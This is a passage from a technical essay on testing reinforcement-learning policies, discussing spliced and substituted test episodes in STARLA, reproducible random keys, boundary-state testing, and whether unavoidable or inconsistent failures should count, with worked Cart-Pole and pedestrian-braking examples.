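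This argument has exceptions. If the search cuts an episode at its first state, the new episode can begin in the middle of another run, which may not be a permitted starting state. Mutation can also create a new starting state. Because the pole is unstable, rounding errors in a stored state might grow until the repeated run departs from the original. The argument also would not apply if Zolfagharian and colleagues had added randomness to the standard problems. None of these exceptions seems likely to account for most of the failures that STARLA finds in Cart-Pole.

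Zolfagharian and colleagues do not report how many confirmed failures needed no substitutions. They describe deviations as "not frequent" in their discussion, but list "frequent replacement of states" among the threats to their study. Zolfagharian's thesis repeats the check and the cosine figures unchanged. It adds a plot of one re-executed Mountain Car episode in which the car crosses the border at −1.2, but Zolfagharian does not say in the accompanying text whether the policy needed any substitutions.

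Occasional substitutions may well be harmless in some environments. When Pang and colleagues forced a driving agent's steering in one frame in 100, they saw no collisions. But they chose the frames at random, whereas a substitution occurs where the policy would leave a path that once led to failure, so a single one could determine whether the episode fails.

The missing count also affects the comparison with random testing. Random testing finds only unaided failures, because the tester runs the policy and watches. STARLA found more failures than random testing for the same number of runs, but some of the difference may come from substitution rather than a better search.

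### Stricter checks

A tester could check the listed episode itself step by step, putting the simulator in each listed state, applying the listed action, and comparing the result with the next listed state. Each comparison gives one factor in the episode's probability. In a spliced episode, only the joins need checking, since the simulator already produced the other steps. The episode in the example above would fail at its join.

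With a tight tolerance, such a check would probably reject nearly every spliced episode. This may be why Zolfagharian and colleagues chose a more lenient one, although they do not say so.

| Check | What the tester does | What a pass proves about a failing episode |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step comparison | Simulates each listed step separately and compares the result with the list, then compares the policy's choice in each listed state with the listed action | Every listed step is possible, and the policy would choose every listed action, within the tolerance |
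| Unaided run | Sets the listed start and gives the policy only the simulator's actual states | The policy fails from this start |
| STARLA's re-execution | Sets the listed start and substitutes listed states when the policy departs from the list | The listed actions lead to failure from this start, and the policy takes them if it receives certain altered observations |

Even the step-by-step comparison does not guarantee that a real run will reach the failure, because small errors within the tolerance can grow. The unaided run avoids this problem and is the most direct evidence of a failure. But it uses only the starting state from the list, so a tester who plans to rely on it has little reason to splice episodes. Searching over starting states, as MDPFuzz does, would be simpler.

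### Objections from the 2023 review

In their 2023 review, Mazouni and colleagues object that STARLA considers validity too late, and they say that Zolfagharian and colleagues had difficulty keeping altered episodes consistent or realistic. They also point out that the abstract states come from recorded data, so an altered episode may contain states that belong to no abstract state. They do not discuss substitution.

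Zolfagharian and colleagues had anticipated both problems in the STARLA paper, which came out before the review. Matching abstract states and restricting mutation to plausible changes make a valid episode more likely but don't guarantee it, so the check depends mostly on re-execution, which substitution weakens. I think the reviewers' concern on this point was justified, perhaps more than they realised.

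Zolfagharian and colleagues ran the agent and counted the new abstract states it reached. On average, they found eight in Mountain Car, where they already had 93, and 209 in Cart-Pole, where they already had 1,035. They respond that the random forest was accurate on the known abstract states and that a tester could retrain it when new ones appear. The accuracy figures are only partly reassuring because they come from the dataset that supplied the known states, so they are weak evidence of accuracy on new ones.

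The random forest only helps decide which episodes to flag. If its prediction is wrong for an episode with unfamiliar states, the search may miss a failure or waste a run, but the error can't make the tester confirm a false failure, because re-execution does not use abstract states.

### Re-execution in a random environment

In a random environment, a real failure may not recur when the tester reruns the episode. Suppose a gust pushes the cart left or right with equal probability at every step. A recorded run of 100 steps is valid because all its gusts could happen, but the chance of getting the same gusts again is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. If the cart left the track because of an unlucky series of gusts, it may well stay on the track the second time, and a tester who discards the episode for that reason loses a real failure.

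The remedy is to store the randomness with the test. Simulators usually get their random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that computes a random-looking sequence from a starting value. The same starting value, which programmers call a seed or key, always gives the same sequence. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore define a test case as a pair:

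x = (s₀, key)

Here s₀ is the simulator's initial state, and the key fixes every random event in the environment. Running policy π on the test case gives a trajectory, exec(x, π). The verdict is

O(x, π) = TC(exec(x, π))

where TC, the testing criterion, is 1 if the trajectory fails and 0 if it passes. Betten and colleagues also make random policies deterministic by always taking the most likely action. Each test case then gives exactly one trajectory for a given policy, and anyone with the same simulator and policy can reproduce it.

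In experiments with this definition on simplified versions of four Atari games, a run counted as a failure if it ended within its first ten steps. Breakout, one of the four, has no randomness in its transitions, so the initial state alone determines what happens. In a game with random transitions, the same initial state can lead to a pass with one random key and a failure with another.

A test case in this form lists no later states or actions, so nothing in it can conflict with what the policy does, and no substitution is needed. The initial state can still be invalid. Betten and colleagues designed their mutation operators to keep each part of the state within its permitted range, but a combination of permitted values may never arise in play. The test case must also store the simulator's full state, not just the policy's observation. For a car that drives by camera, a picture of the road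 is not enough to restore the speeds of surrounding vehicles.

STARLA could store keys for its ordinary runs, which would make them repeat exactly. This would not work for its spliced episodes, because the two halves of a splice generally come from runs with different random events, and there may be no key that produces both. Even a tester who could choose every gust separately might find none strong enough to carry the cart across the join. But if the tester fixed the random events in advance, chance could no longer explain a mismatch between the run and the list, so randomness would no longer be a reason for substitution.

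Always taking the most likely action changes the policy under test. If a policy pushes left 90% of the time and right 10% of the time in some state, the deterministic version never pushes right there, so the tester will miss any failure that depends on pushing right. If the policy will act randomly in use, it would be better to keep its randomness and use the key to fix its choices as well. Two policies tested with the same key may still face different events, because in some simulators different actions change how many random numbers the program draws, which changes everything after that point.

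A failure under one random key shows that the policy can fail from that start, but not how often it does. Suppose a policy fails from a certain start under one key in a thousand. A search that tries 1,000 random keys has about a 63% chance of finding at least one failure. That failure would be real and reproducible, even though the policy succeeds from that start 99.9% of the time. To estimate how often the policy fails from there, the tester has to run it with many new keys chosen independently of the search.

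## Does a failure count if the agent would not have acted that way?

Suppose a Cart-Pole episode starts near the centre of the track and every step obeys the simulator's equations. On six steps before step 80, the episode lists a push to the left where the policy, though almost undecided, would have pushed right. Those pushes tip the pole to the right, and the cart has to follow it. At step 80 the cart is at position 0.3, moving right at 0.3 units per second. From then on every listed push is the policy's own, but the cart keeps gaining speed and leaves the track at step 180. If the policy runs by itself from the episode's starting state, the cart stays near the centre for all 200 steps.

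This episode is valid and failing but inconsistent. There are at least four reasonable answers to whether it should count against the policy.

### What some other policy would do

On the strictest view, a failure should not count if the policy would not have taken the actions that led to it. The policy would never make the six pushes, so the episode adds nothing to its failure rate. It shows what a slightly different policy would do. If testers counted such episodes, they could make almost any policy look dangerous, because it is easy to write a series of steering commands that makes a car crash.

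Xu and colleagues follow this rule by counting only the final agent's failures, and they also exclude those that a search merely replays from the training log. Both of their search algorithms still start from the logged failures, which can indicate where to look for failures of the final agent even when they come from an earlier version of it.

In the driving simulator used by Biagiola and Tonella (2023) in *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems*, small timing differences mean that the same driving network can receive slightly different camera images each time it runs from the same start. A network that is almost undecided may then steer left in one run and right in the next. The strict answer assumes that there is a fixed fact about what the policy would do, which isn't quite true here. In such a simulator, a single rerun is not enough to dismiss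 an episode as inconsistent.

### Failures that need a wrong reading

The policy might also push left on those six steps if its sensors were slightly wrong. The episode would then count as a robustness failure. Researchers often test for such failures with observation attacks, which alter the agent's input but not the environment. Zolfagharian and colleagues describe work by Huang and colleagues in which imperceptible changes to the input made agents much worse at Atari games.

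An observation attack does not change the cart's actual state, so the cart's motion remains physically possible and only the reading can be unrealistic. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make the same distinction between changing the state of a game and changing only the agent's perception of it. Zolfagharian and colleagues' objection that such attacks lead to unrealistic states is therefore loosely worded. Their evidence for it is also thin, because the work they cite, by Ghamizi and colleagues, concerns credit-scoring systems.

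The objection is reasonable when no real sensor would give the altered reading, but then it applies equally to STARLA's observation substitution. Limiting the size of the errors would settle much of the dispute.

Take a valid episode and a policy without memory. For each step, find the smallest reading error that would make the policy choose the listed action, then take the largest of these errors over the whole episode:

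ε(e) = maxₜ min { |δ| : π(sₜ + δ) = aₜ }

Here δ is the error added to the reading of state sₜ, |δ| is its size, and π(sₜ + δ) is the action the policy chooses when it receives the wrong reading. The episode could happen if the sensor can be wrong by ε(e) in any direction and at any step, but it is impossible if the sensor's errors are always smaller than that. A consistent episode has ε(e) = 0.

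Suppose ε for the cart episode is 0.01 radians (about 0.6 degrees) in the pole-angle reading. An engineer whose sensor can be off by 0.02 radians should take the failure seriously, while one whose sensor is never off by more than 0.001 radians can ignore it.

An episode can stay within the limit and still be very unlikely to happen by chance. If the errors are independent from step to step and normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.005 radians, the probability of an error of at least 0.01 radians in the required direction is about 2.3% on each step. The chance of this happening on all six steps is about one in seven billion. This estimate applies to ordinary noise, not to an attacker who can choose the errors.

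A badly calibrated sensor is more worrying because it is always wrong in the same direction and could produce all six errors. But it would also change the policy's choices on other steps, so the tester would have to run the policy with that constant error to find out whether the cart still leaves the track.

### When only the path is foreign

After step 80, the policy fails even with correct readings. If the tester puts the simulator in the step-80 state and gives the policy control, the policy drives the cart off the track. It could easily avoid this by pushing left every time, which would stop the cart within two steps. The pole would then fall, but STARLA's requirement allows that.

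The policy would not have taken this path to the step-80 state, but it chose every action from there on. The tester can show that it failed to recover from that state without claiming anything about how the cart got there.

Witty and colleagues call a state on-policy if the policy reaches it when running by itself, off-policy if only other policies reach it, and unreachable if no policy can reach it from a normal start. The step-80 state is off-policy. They put an agent in an off-policy state by starting it from a position in a recorded human game or from the middle of another agent's run, or by interrupting its own run with 10 or 20 random actions.

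They tried all of these methods, along with several unreachable states, on Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player earns points by covering line segments and has to avoid five enemies. The agent overestimated its future reward in both off-policy and unreachable states. It did worst when they moved the player's starting place or filled in a few segments in advance. In those games it mostly stood still, and often the game ended before it covered a single segment. Agents trained on such starts could still do well from them. One trained with random starting places earned 90% of the ordinary agent's usual reward, and one trained with filled segments earned 77%.

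### Boundary states in Super Mario Bros.

Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, choose the dangerous situations systematically. In their terms, a state is unsafe if it violates safety, as when Mario loses a life, and bad if every policy will end up in an unsafe state from there. A boundary state is not bad, but at least one action in it can lead to a bad state. The test has five steps:

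1. Run a depth-first search for a way to complete the level. The search tries one action after another until it reaches an unsafe state, then goes back to the last state with an untried action and continues from there. The route that finally reaches the goal is the reference trace.
2. Mark the states on the reference trace where the search had to back out of a branch because every continuation failed. These are the boundary states.
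3. Replay the actions of the reference trace until Mario is at or near a boundary state.
4. Let the agent choose the next 40 actions. It fails the test if it reaches an unsafe state in that time.
5. Repeat each test ten times and record how often the agent fails.

If the environment is random, the search has to try each action more than once. The number of tries needed to see an outcome of probability p at least once, with confidence c, is

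n = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

It takes 22 tries to have 90% confidence of seeing an outcome with a probability of 10% at least once. The 90% applies to each outcome separately, so a search involving many such outcomes will probably miss some of them.

Tappler and colleagues tested agents that had trained for 80,000 episodes with different sets of moves. An agent that could only run fast and jump to the right failed about 10% of the tests at boundary states. The agent with the most moves, which could also run slowly to the right and press up and down, failed about 38%. Starting the agents slightly before or after the boundary states revealed failures that the simpler tests had missed. The agents had the fewest failures at the early boundary states, which they had explored most.

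The tester chooses the most dangerous moments, so the 38% is not a failure rate for normal play. The comparison between agents may also be a little unfair. The search used only the two moves available to the safer agent, so that agent had probably met more of these situations during training.

The agent can reach the goal from any state on the reference trace by following the rest of the trace. Tappler and colleagues keep most of their tests on the trace for this reason, since an agent in a bad state cannot avoid failing. But one group of tests tries every combination of the last few actions before a boundary state, and some combinations could leave Mario already falling into a pit. Tappler and colleagues reject a test as invalid only if the replayed actions consistently end the game before the agent takes over. Some failures in this group may therefore have been unavoidable, and whether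 those should count is a separate question.

Zolfagharian and colleagues say that this method works only for agents with a stochastic policy. That seems to be a mistake, because Tappler and colleagues define a policy as deterministic and expect the agent to act randomly only to break ties. The criticism makes more sense as a version of the strict answer, under which a deterministic agent does not need to be able to escape from a reference trace it would never follow.

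Their other criticisms are stronger. A reference trace may be hard to find, and a single trace passes near only some of the dangers in a complex environment. They also warn that trying every action repeatedly takes a lot of computation. In Super Mario Bros. the search took a few minutes on a laptop, but it had only two moves to try.

### Boundary states on the road

Biagiola and Tonella's tool, GenBo, uses no path. It places a simulated car on a track with a chosen position, heading and speed, then hands control to a driving network. It searches for two nearby states where the network stays in its lane for 12.5 seconds from one but not from the other. In one such pair, the car had the same position and heading, but the network kept control at about 24 km/h and lost it at about 27 km/h.

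The search starts with states from a run by an autopilot that knows the exact track layout. It makes them harder by moving the car off the lane's centre, turning it away from the direction of the road or increasing its speed. Once the network fails from both states of a pair, a binary search back through the easier pairs finds one on the boundary.

Biagiola and Tonella tested a lane-keeping network at four stages of training. Every version could drive two laps of the track from a normal start, but GenBo found an average of 10.7 boundary pairs per search for the least trained version and 5.9 for the best. They also put the autopilot in the states where each version had failed. It stayed in its lane 89% of the time in the best version's failure states and at least 99% of the time in those of the other versions, so most of these failures were avoidable.

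They then retrained the two best versions on examples of the autopilot driving from the failing states. Average success on eight other tracks rose from 8.8% to 32.8% for one version and from 18.8% to 32.5% for the other. This suggests that failures from artificial starting states can reveal weaknesses that also matter in ordinary driving. But they did not compare these networks with ones retrained on an equal amount of additional data from ordinary driving, so some of the improvement may come from having more data.

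It is less clear that the car could get into all of these states. GenBo accepts a state if the car's centre is in the lane, its speed is at most 30 km/h and its heading is within 20 degrees of the road's. Biagiola and Tonella say that these limits ensure the network can reach the state, but the limits only restrict position, speed and heading separately. In their setup the car slows down as it steers more sharply, so it may never be in a tight bend at 30 km/h unless someone puts it there. The failures can also be intermittent, because Biagiola and Tonella kept any pair that was on the boundary in at least one of ten repetitions.

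### States that a later policy may reach

The probability that a run passes through a state s and then fails is

P(failure through s) = P(reaching s) × P(failing from s)

Starting the agent in s measures the second factor. For the cart at step 80, the first factor is zero as long as the policy stays the same and nothing disturbs the cart. But developers retrain policies, the weather changes, and a human driver may hand over control in a difficult situation. Similarly, a language model may have to continue a conversation that someone else began. A tester who expects such changes has a reason to count the failure even though the current policy never reaches that state.

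In the cart episode, retraining is the most obvious risk because the policy was almost undecided on all six steps, so a small change could reverse those choices. Wind could have a similar effect, but each gust would have to change the pole's angular velocity by about 0.6 radians per second, the difference between the effects of a left push and a right push. Engineers can judge whether gusts that strong are likely where the cart will run.

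Retraining also changes the probability of failing from s. In Biagiola and Tonella's experiments, the second version of the network recovered in 96% of attempts from states where the first had failed. But when they retrained the best version on states from a simpler search, its success on one track fell from 56% to 0.14%. Because the old result may no longer hold, it makes sense to keep the dangerous state as a test and run it again on each new policy.

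Betten and colleagues build test suites from starting states that are likely to expose flaws in any policy. A new policy can then pass these general tests before it undergoes more resource-intensive testing aimed at that policy. They exclude unsolvable states, because failing from one gives no information about a policy's quality.

This approach could allow too many tests, because the agent might one day reach almost any state. To keep the list manageable, the tester should be able to describe a plausible way for the agent to reach each state, such as a planned round of retraining or a gust of a certain strength.

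### One episode, four verdicts

The same cart episode gets a different verdict depending on what the tester wants to know:

| Question | How to find out | Verdict on the cart episode |
|---|---|---|
| Does the policy fail from this start now? | Run it from the start with accurate readings | No |
| Is it robust to sensor errors? | Compare ε(e) with the largest error the sensor can make | Not if the pole-angle reading can be off by 0.01 radians |
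| Can it recover from this situation? | Start it in the step-80 state | No, although recovery is possible |
| Will it be safe after a change? | Run each new policy from the step-80 state, and estimate how likely it is to get there | Unknown until someone runs the new policy |

One of these qualities can even increase as another decreases. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) found this in *FailPoint-X*, using a robot policy that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. They collected situations in which the policy had begun to fail, had a person take over from some of them, and trained the policy on the recoveries. They then restarted it from 240 failures they had kept out of the training. Its recovery rate was 29.4 percentage points higher than that of a version given the same amount of extra training on ordinary demonstrations.

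But from normal starts, the retrained policy's success rate was 30.0 points lower than the original policy's. Adding ordinary demonstrations to the training reduced this loss to 16.5 points but made the policy worse at recovering. With a stricter time limit, the added demonstrations made little difference to the loss. Li and colleagues describe the tests from normal starts as exploratory, so the exact figures are less certain than the recovery result. Even so, a tester would have preferred the retrained policy if they looked only at recovery and the original if they looked only at normal starts.

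## Does a failure count if no agent could have avoided it?

A car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 12 metres ahead and stops in its path. The policy driving the car needs 0.2 seconds to react and can then brake at 7 m/s². The distance it needs to stop is

d = v·t + v² / (2b) = 15 × 0.2 + 15² / (2 × 7) ≈ 19 m

Braking cannot prevent a collision if a car travelling at 15 m/s is 12 metres from a pedestrian in its path, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s². The car covers 3 metres before the brakes act and has 9 metres left, so it hits the pedestrian at √(15² − 2 × 7 × 9), or about 10 m/s.

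Any policy that relies on braking fails this test, so the failure alone doesn't separate good policies from bad ones, but the impact speed does. A policy that reacts 0.2 seconds later hits the pedestrian at about 12 m/s, and one that never brakes hits the pedestrian at 15 m/s. It therefore makes sense to leave the collision out of the failure count but still record the impact speed.

Whether the scenario is unsolvable also depends on which actions the car can take. If it keeps its speed and swerves, it has 0.6 seconds between reacting and reaching the pedestrian. A sideways acceleration of 7 m/s² would move it 1.26 metres in that time. A car 1.8 metres wide needs to move about 1.15 metres to clear a pedestrian half a metre wide standing in the middle of its path. Real cars take a moment to start turning, so the swerve would probably fail too, but the margin is too narrow to call the scenario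 unsolvable from the braking formula alone.

### Where the episode begins

A tester has to judge solvability from the start of the episode, because the policy's earlier actions may have made the collision unavoidable. Suppose the episode begins with the car passing a row of parked vans at 11 m/s, and the policy speeds up to 15 m/s before the pedestrian appears 12 metres ahead. The scenario is solvable, because the car can stop within 12 metres at 11.6 m/s or less, so holding the original speed would have been enough. If the tester instead starts the episode at 15 m/s with the pedestrian already 12 metres ahead, braking cannot prevent the collision. Only the first episode counts against the policy, even though the last second is identical in both.

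If we judged whether a crash was avoidable from its final moments, we would excuse nearly every crash, because by then the car is already in what Tappler and colleagues call a bad state.

The definition of solvability also has a weakness in the opposite direction. It requires only that some sequence of actions works, and we can choose that sequence knowing everything that will happen. If the car starts at 15 m/s well before the van, we can slow it down in time because we know about the pedestrian, which the policy can't yet observe. A fairer test is whether a policy could avoid the collision using only what it can observe. A policy could do this by slowing to 11.6 m/s beside every parked van, but the engineers may not want a car that drives so cautiously. Solvability therefore shows that the collision could have been avoided, but we also need to make a judgement about the requirement before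 we can say that the policy should have avoided it.

### When another policy does better

Researchers in AI planning, which studies how to find sequences of actions that reach a goal, compare the policy with alternatives. *Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues, 2022) defines a bug as a state from which some other policy does better. If c(s) is the cost that the tested policy incurs from state s, and c*(s) is the lowest cost that any policy could achieve from s, then s is a bug when c(s) > c*(s).

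This definition works well for the pedestrian example. If the cost is the impact speed and the car can only brake, hitting the pedestrian at 12 m/s is a bug because another policy would have slowed to 10 m/s, but hitting them at 10 m/s is not a bug. If the cost is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, neither is a bug because no policy could have avoided the collision.

The difficulty is finding c*(s). Deciding whether a state is a bug is as hard as optimal planning itself, according to *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023). Steinmetz and colleagues therefore use bounds. Suppose a tester knows that c*(s) lies between an optimistic bound L and a pessimistic bound U:

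- If c(s) > U, the state is a bug.
- If c(s) ≤ L, it is not.
- If c(s) lies between them, the question stays open.

Any plan that reaches the goal gives a value for U, so a tester can prove a bug by finding one plan better than the policy's, without knowing the best plan. Steinmetz and colleagues tried different test oracles, which are procedures that decide whether a test reveals a bug. One looks for improvements to the policy's own plan. Another searches ahead by running the policy from other states, in case it does better from one of them.

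Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, avoid planning altogether. They compare the policy's performance on a state s with its performance on a relaxed version t, which is easier to solve. If the policy does worse on t, then

c(t) > c(s) ≥ c*(s) ≥ c*(t)

so t must be a bug. For example, if a car stops for a stationary pedestrian who appears at 22 metres but hits one who appears at 30, the second collision was avoidable. The braking that worked at 22 metres would also have worked at 30. If the car hits both pedestrians, the comparison gives no verdict.

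The argument depends on t really being easier. Extra distance makes a stationary pedestrian easier to avoid, but it can make a moving one harder to avoid, because the car may now arrive just as the pedestrian reaches its lane. Eniser and colleagues designed their relaxations by hand for three Atari-like games, making obstacles easier to avoid. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* describes a way to derive such relaxations automatically in planning problems. The method uses simulation relations, which hold between two states when one can match whatever is possible from the other.

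Such comparisons look promising for driving. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) call one test harder than another if every safe response to it is also safe in the other, so the easier test is a relaxation of the harder one. They call an autopilot rational if passing a harder test implies passing the easier ones. They tested eight open autopilots for this and a related property, and most fell short. If an autopilot passes the harder test but fails the easier one, the failure was avoidable, and no planner is needed to show it.

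A tester can also train a rival, or challenger, to expose cases where the tested agent could have done better, as *Learning from the Test* (2026) describes. In five environments, challengers trained with BCQ (batch-constrained Q-learning) found the most such cases. Those trained with CQL (conservative Q-learning) sometimes earned higher rewards but found fewer. The best agent overall is thus not necessarily the best oracle, presumably because an oracle needs to do well in the particular situations where the tested agent does badly.

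### Searching for a way out

Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, take a more direct approach. Their tool, AIProbe, tries to solve each test itself:

1. It generates varied tests by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each parameter into equal intervals and draws values from all of them.
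2. It searches for a plan that solves each test, using the agent's available actions but not its policy or its model of the world.
3. It runs the agent on the solvable tests. If the agent fails where the search succeeded, AIProbe reports an agent error. If the search found no plan, it reports an environment error.

The search divides each variable into 100 bins and estimates the length of a plan by counting the bins between the current state and the goal. It then samples several random action sequences of that length, runs them in the simulator, and continues from where each one ends, up to a depth limit. If a sequence leads to an unsafe state, the search backs up and tries something else. If this finds no plan, AIProbe runs a breadth-first search, which tries every one-action plan, then every two-action plan, and so on.

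The estimate can be far off. In an example from Mehta and colleagues, the agent has to get from (32, 23) to (13, 2) on a 32-by-32 grid. The goal is 40 cells away, but the estimate is 124 actions because each cell spans about three bins. As written, the pseudocode also checks for the goal only at the end of each sequence. Unless the simulator stops at the goal, the search could miss a sequence that passes through it.

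Mehta and colleagues tried AIProbe in five domains. In ACAS Xu, an aircraft has to avoid another aircraft. In cooperative navigation, three agents have to occupy three landmarks without colliding. Flappy Bird is a game about flying through gaps between pipes, and in Lava the agent crosses a grid without stepping on lava. The fifth is Bipedal Walker, a two-legged robot on rough ground. The table gives the average results for 10,000 tests in four of them, with a search limit of 1.5 hours per test:

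| Domain | Solved by the search | Judged unsolvable | Errors by the standard agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 9,975 | 25 | 263 |
| Cooperative navigation | 9,939 | 48 | 98 |
| Flappy Bird | 1,375 | 933 | 268 |
| Lava | 3,185 | 6,815 | 0 |

The Lava results are the strongest evidence for the method. The standard agent, which plans with an accurate model of the grid, failed 6,815 tests, none of which was solvable, and passed all the others. Without the search, a tester would have reported a 68% failure rate for an agent that made no errors.

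Tests written to make an agent fail may be especially likely to be unsolvable, because blocking the route, for example with lava, is an easy way to make any agent fail. Mehta and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a language model, for 10,000 tests that the agent would probably fail. In Lava, the agent failed 8,793 of them, more than it did with AIProbe's own tests. The same agent had solved every solvable Lava test that AIProbe generated, so most of the GPT-4o tests it failed were presumably unsolvable.

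### What a failed search proves

A plan that works in the simulator proves that a test is solvable, but failing to find one proves that the test is unsolvable only if the search has ruled out every possible plan. An exhaustive search is feasible in Lava, which has a limited number of positions and headings. In a separate comparison with a limit of 30 minutes per test, AIProbe's search and breadth-first search both classified 6,938 of 10,000 Lava tests as unsolvable, and neither ran out of time.

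In the other domains, the two searches gave different results. AIProbe's search classified 817 Flappy Bird tests as unsolvable, while breadth-first search classified only 20 that way and ran out of time on 8,569. At least 797 of AIProbe's results therefore have no support from the other search. In cooperative navigation, AIProbe's search classified 34 tests as unsolvable and breadth-first search none. Mehta and colleagues say that AIProbe confirms such results with a breadth-first search, but if that step had confirmed all 817, breadth-first search on its own should have found many more than 20. It seems safer to treat most of the "environment errors" outside Lava as undecided.

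Tests are also undecided when the search runs out of time. In one of the comparisons, the standard agent failed nearly 8,000 of the 10,000 Flappy Bird tests. AIProbe attributes only about 270 of these failures to the agent and 930 to the environment. The other 6,800 or so probably belong to the roughly 7,700 tests on which the search timed out. Leaving these out could make the agent look better than it is, because a test that the search can't solve in time may well be hard but solvable.

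Even correctly attributing a failure to the agent reveals little about what is wrong with the agent. Mehta and colleagues also damaged the ACAS Xu agent deliberately, for example by removing the distance to the other aircraft from its inputs. The damaged versions made fewer errors on average (96 to 125) than the standard one (263) because they flew faster, which happened to take them clear of collisions.

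Bipedal Walker is missing from the table because its physics engine isn't fully deterministic and AIProbe's search assumes that an action always has the same result. The robot failed about 7,880 of 10,000 tests, and AIProbe could not say how many of those failures were avoidable. In a random environment the question itself has to change, because a plan may work only some of the time. One could compare failure probabilities instead:

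avoidable part = P(failure | tested policy) − P(failure | best policy)

If the robot falls in 30% of runs on some terrain and the best possible policy would fall in 5%, then 25 percentage points of the robot's fall rate are avoidable, although no individual fall can be clearly classified as avoidable or unavoidable.

AIProbe's planner can also try actions in the simulator, check the results and go back, so it may avoid a danger that the agent had no way of seeing. Mehta and colleagues count missing information as an agent error, since the developers chose what the agent observes. That is sensible for judging the whole system, but someone who wants to know whether more training would help needs to distinguish failures caused by missing information from those caused by a poor choice of action.

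### When a test breaks the system's assumptions

Some tests are unfair because they violate the conditions the system is meant to work under. In *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023) call the resulting failures spurious. They studied a network traffic shaper, which divides bandwidth between different classes of data, and an aircraft autopilot that has to reach a chosen altitude within 500 seconds in calm air. Any traffic shaper will fail if demand far exceeds the network's capacity, and an aircraft cannot climb with its nose pointing down.

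Engineers often don't know all of a system's assumptions in advance. Jodat and colleagues therefore infer candidates from test results, in four steps:

1. Run an initial set of tests, adding more of whichever result, pass or fail, is rarer.
2. Train several surrogate models, which are fast approximations that predict how clearly a test will pass or fail, and use the most accurate one at each point in the search.
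3. Generate more tests, and run the real system only where the surrogate's error could change the verdict.
4. Learn readable rules from the results that describe which inputs lead to failure.

One rule predicted that the network would fail if its classes 5, 6 and 7 together used more than 75% of their combined maximum bandwidth. A network expert confirmed that these failures were spurious. Another rule predicted that the autopilot would fail if, for the first 300 seconds, the pitch wheel stayed at −28 or below and the throttle at 0.1 or below. The handbook for the aircraft, a De Havilland Beaver, supports this rule. To climb, the pilot has to open the throttle and keep the nose from pointing downwards.

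The learned models had an average accuracy of 83%, a precision of 72% and a recall of 88%. So about 28% of the inputs they predicted would fail passed, and they missed about 12% of the failures. These figures measure how well the models predict failure, and a predictable failure need not be spurious. If a driving policy never braked, the same method could learn the highly accurate rule that the car fails whenever a pedestrian is in its path, and that rule would describe a serious flaw in the policy. Only outside knowledge, such as that from the expert or the handbook, can distinguish spurious failures from real ones.

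Jodat and colleagues do not suggest ignoring spurious failures. A pilot may make a mistake or a sensor may break, so the system needs safeguards against invalid inputs, and engineers could use the autopilot rule to design one. The failures still don't belong in a measure of how well the autopilot climbs. Similarly, the collision with the pedestrian at 12 metres may not be evidence against the policy's braking, but it could be a good reason to limit the car's speed beside parked vans.

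### Collisions that another vehicle causes

In driving tests, a search can make the tested car crash by making other vehicles drive badly. Li and colleagues call it false rejection when a car fails a test that it could not have handled within its normal capabilities. They collected figures from several earlier studies:

| Source of the accidents | Accidents | Not attributable to the tested car |
|---|---|---|
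| Other vehicles with random starts and constant speeds | 1,109 | 1,109 (100%) |
| AV-Fuzzer | 192 | 151 (78.6%) |
| DriveFuzz | 31 | 10 (32.3%) |
| Random starts in the Carla Leaderboard | 104 | 25 (24.0%) |
| Other vehicles trained by reinforcement learning | 256 to 290 | 5.9% to 36.7% |

AV-Fuzzer and DriveFuzz are search tools for driving tests, and the Carla Leaderboard is a public benchmark. The figures show that the problem is common, but they are a poor basis for ranking the generators because the studies may have judged responsibility differently.

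A collision can be another driver's responsibility and still be avoidable. Suppose another car runs a stop sign and blocks the road 40 metres ahead of the tested car. The other driver is at fault, but the tested car, travelling at 15 m/s, needs only 19 metres to stop. Li and colleagues would not count such a collision as a failure, because normal operating conditions include other drivers obeying the rules. That is defensible for a test of behaviour under those conditions, but drivers do run stop signs, and a car that makes no attempt to brake has a weakness its developers should know about. The percentages in the table are therefore not estimates of how many accidents were unavoidable.

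Some generators are designed to produce only scenarios with a safe way out. They make a scenario gradually harder, for instance by adding vehicles, and use a reference controller or a constraint solver to check that a safe response still exists. They stop when the check no longer finds one. Biagiola and Tonella used their autopilot in a similar way.

These generators share AIProbe's limitation. If the reference controller crashes, a better one might have avoided the crash, so the generator may discard the hardest solvable scenarios, which would best test a good policy. Li and colleagues also point out that computing a safe response can be as complex as designing an autopilot. For simple situations, they prefer mathematical analysis, as in the braking calculation above. They recommend short scenarios in which the tested car has to give way. The other vehicles can then follow fixed paths, as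 long as they obey the traffic rules and leave the tested car enough room at the start.

Removing impossible scenarios shouldn't leave only easy ones. Li and colleagues describe a car merging into a main road at the same constant speed as an approaching vehicle. If a collision is possible only when both are within 5 metres of the merge point, they cannot collide when their distances from that point differ by more than 10 metres. The tested car would then pass even if it ignored the other vehicle. Li and colleagues call this false acceptance and suggest using tests that the car will fail unless it changes its speed.

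### Validity rules in recent driving tools

Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, present EVITA, a tool that avoids some arguments about responsibility by having the software under test drive every car. If two cars have an avoidable collision, at least one copy of the software could have prevented it. EVITA's search changes the cars' starting positions, speeds and destinations, as well as the timing of traffic lights. It accepts a scenario if it meets four conditions:

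1. Each car starts on the road, at a speed within set limits.
2. Cars in the same lane start far enough apart to avoid a collision.
3. Each car starts at least a minimum distance from its destination.
4. Each car can reach its destination by road without breaking a traffic rule.

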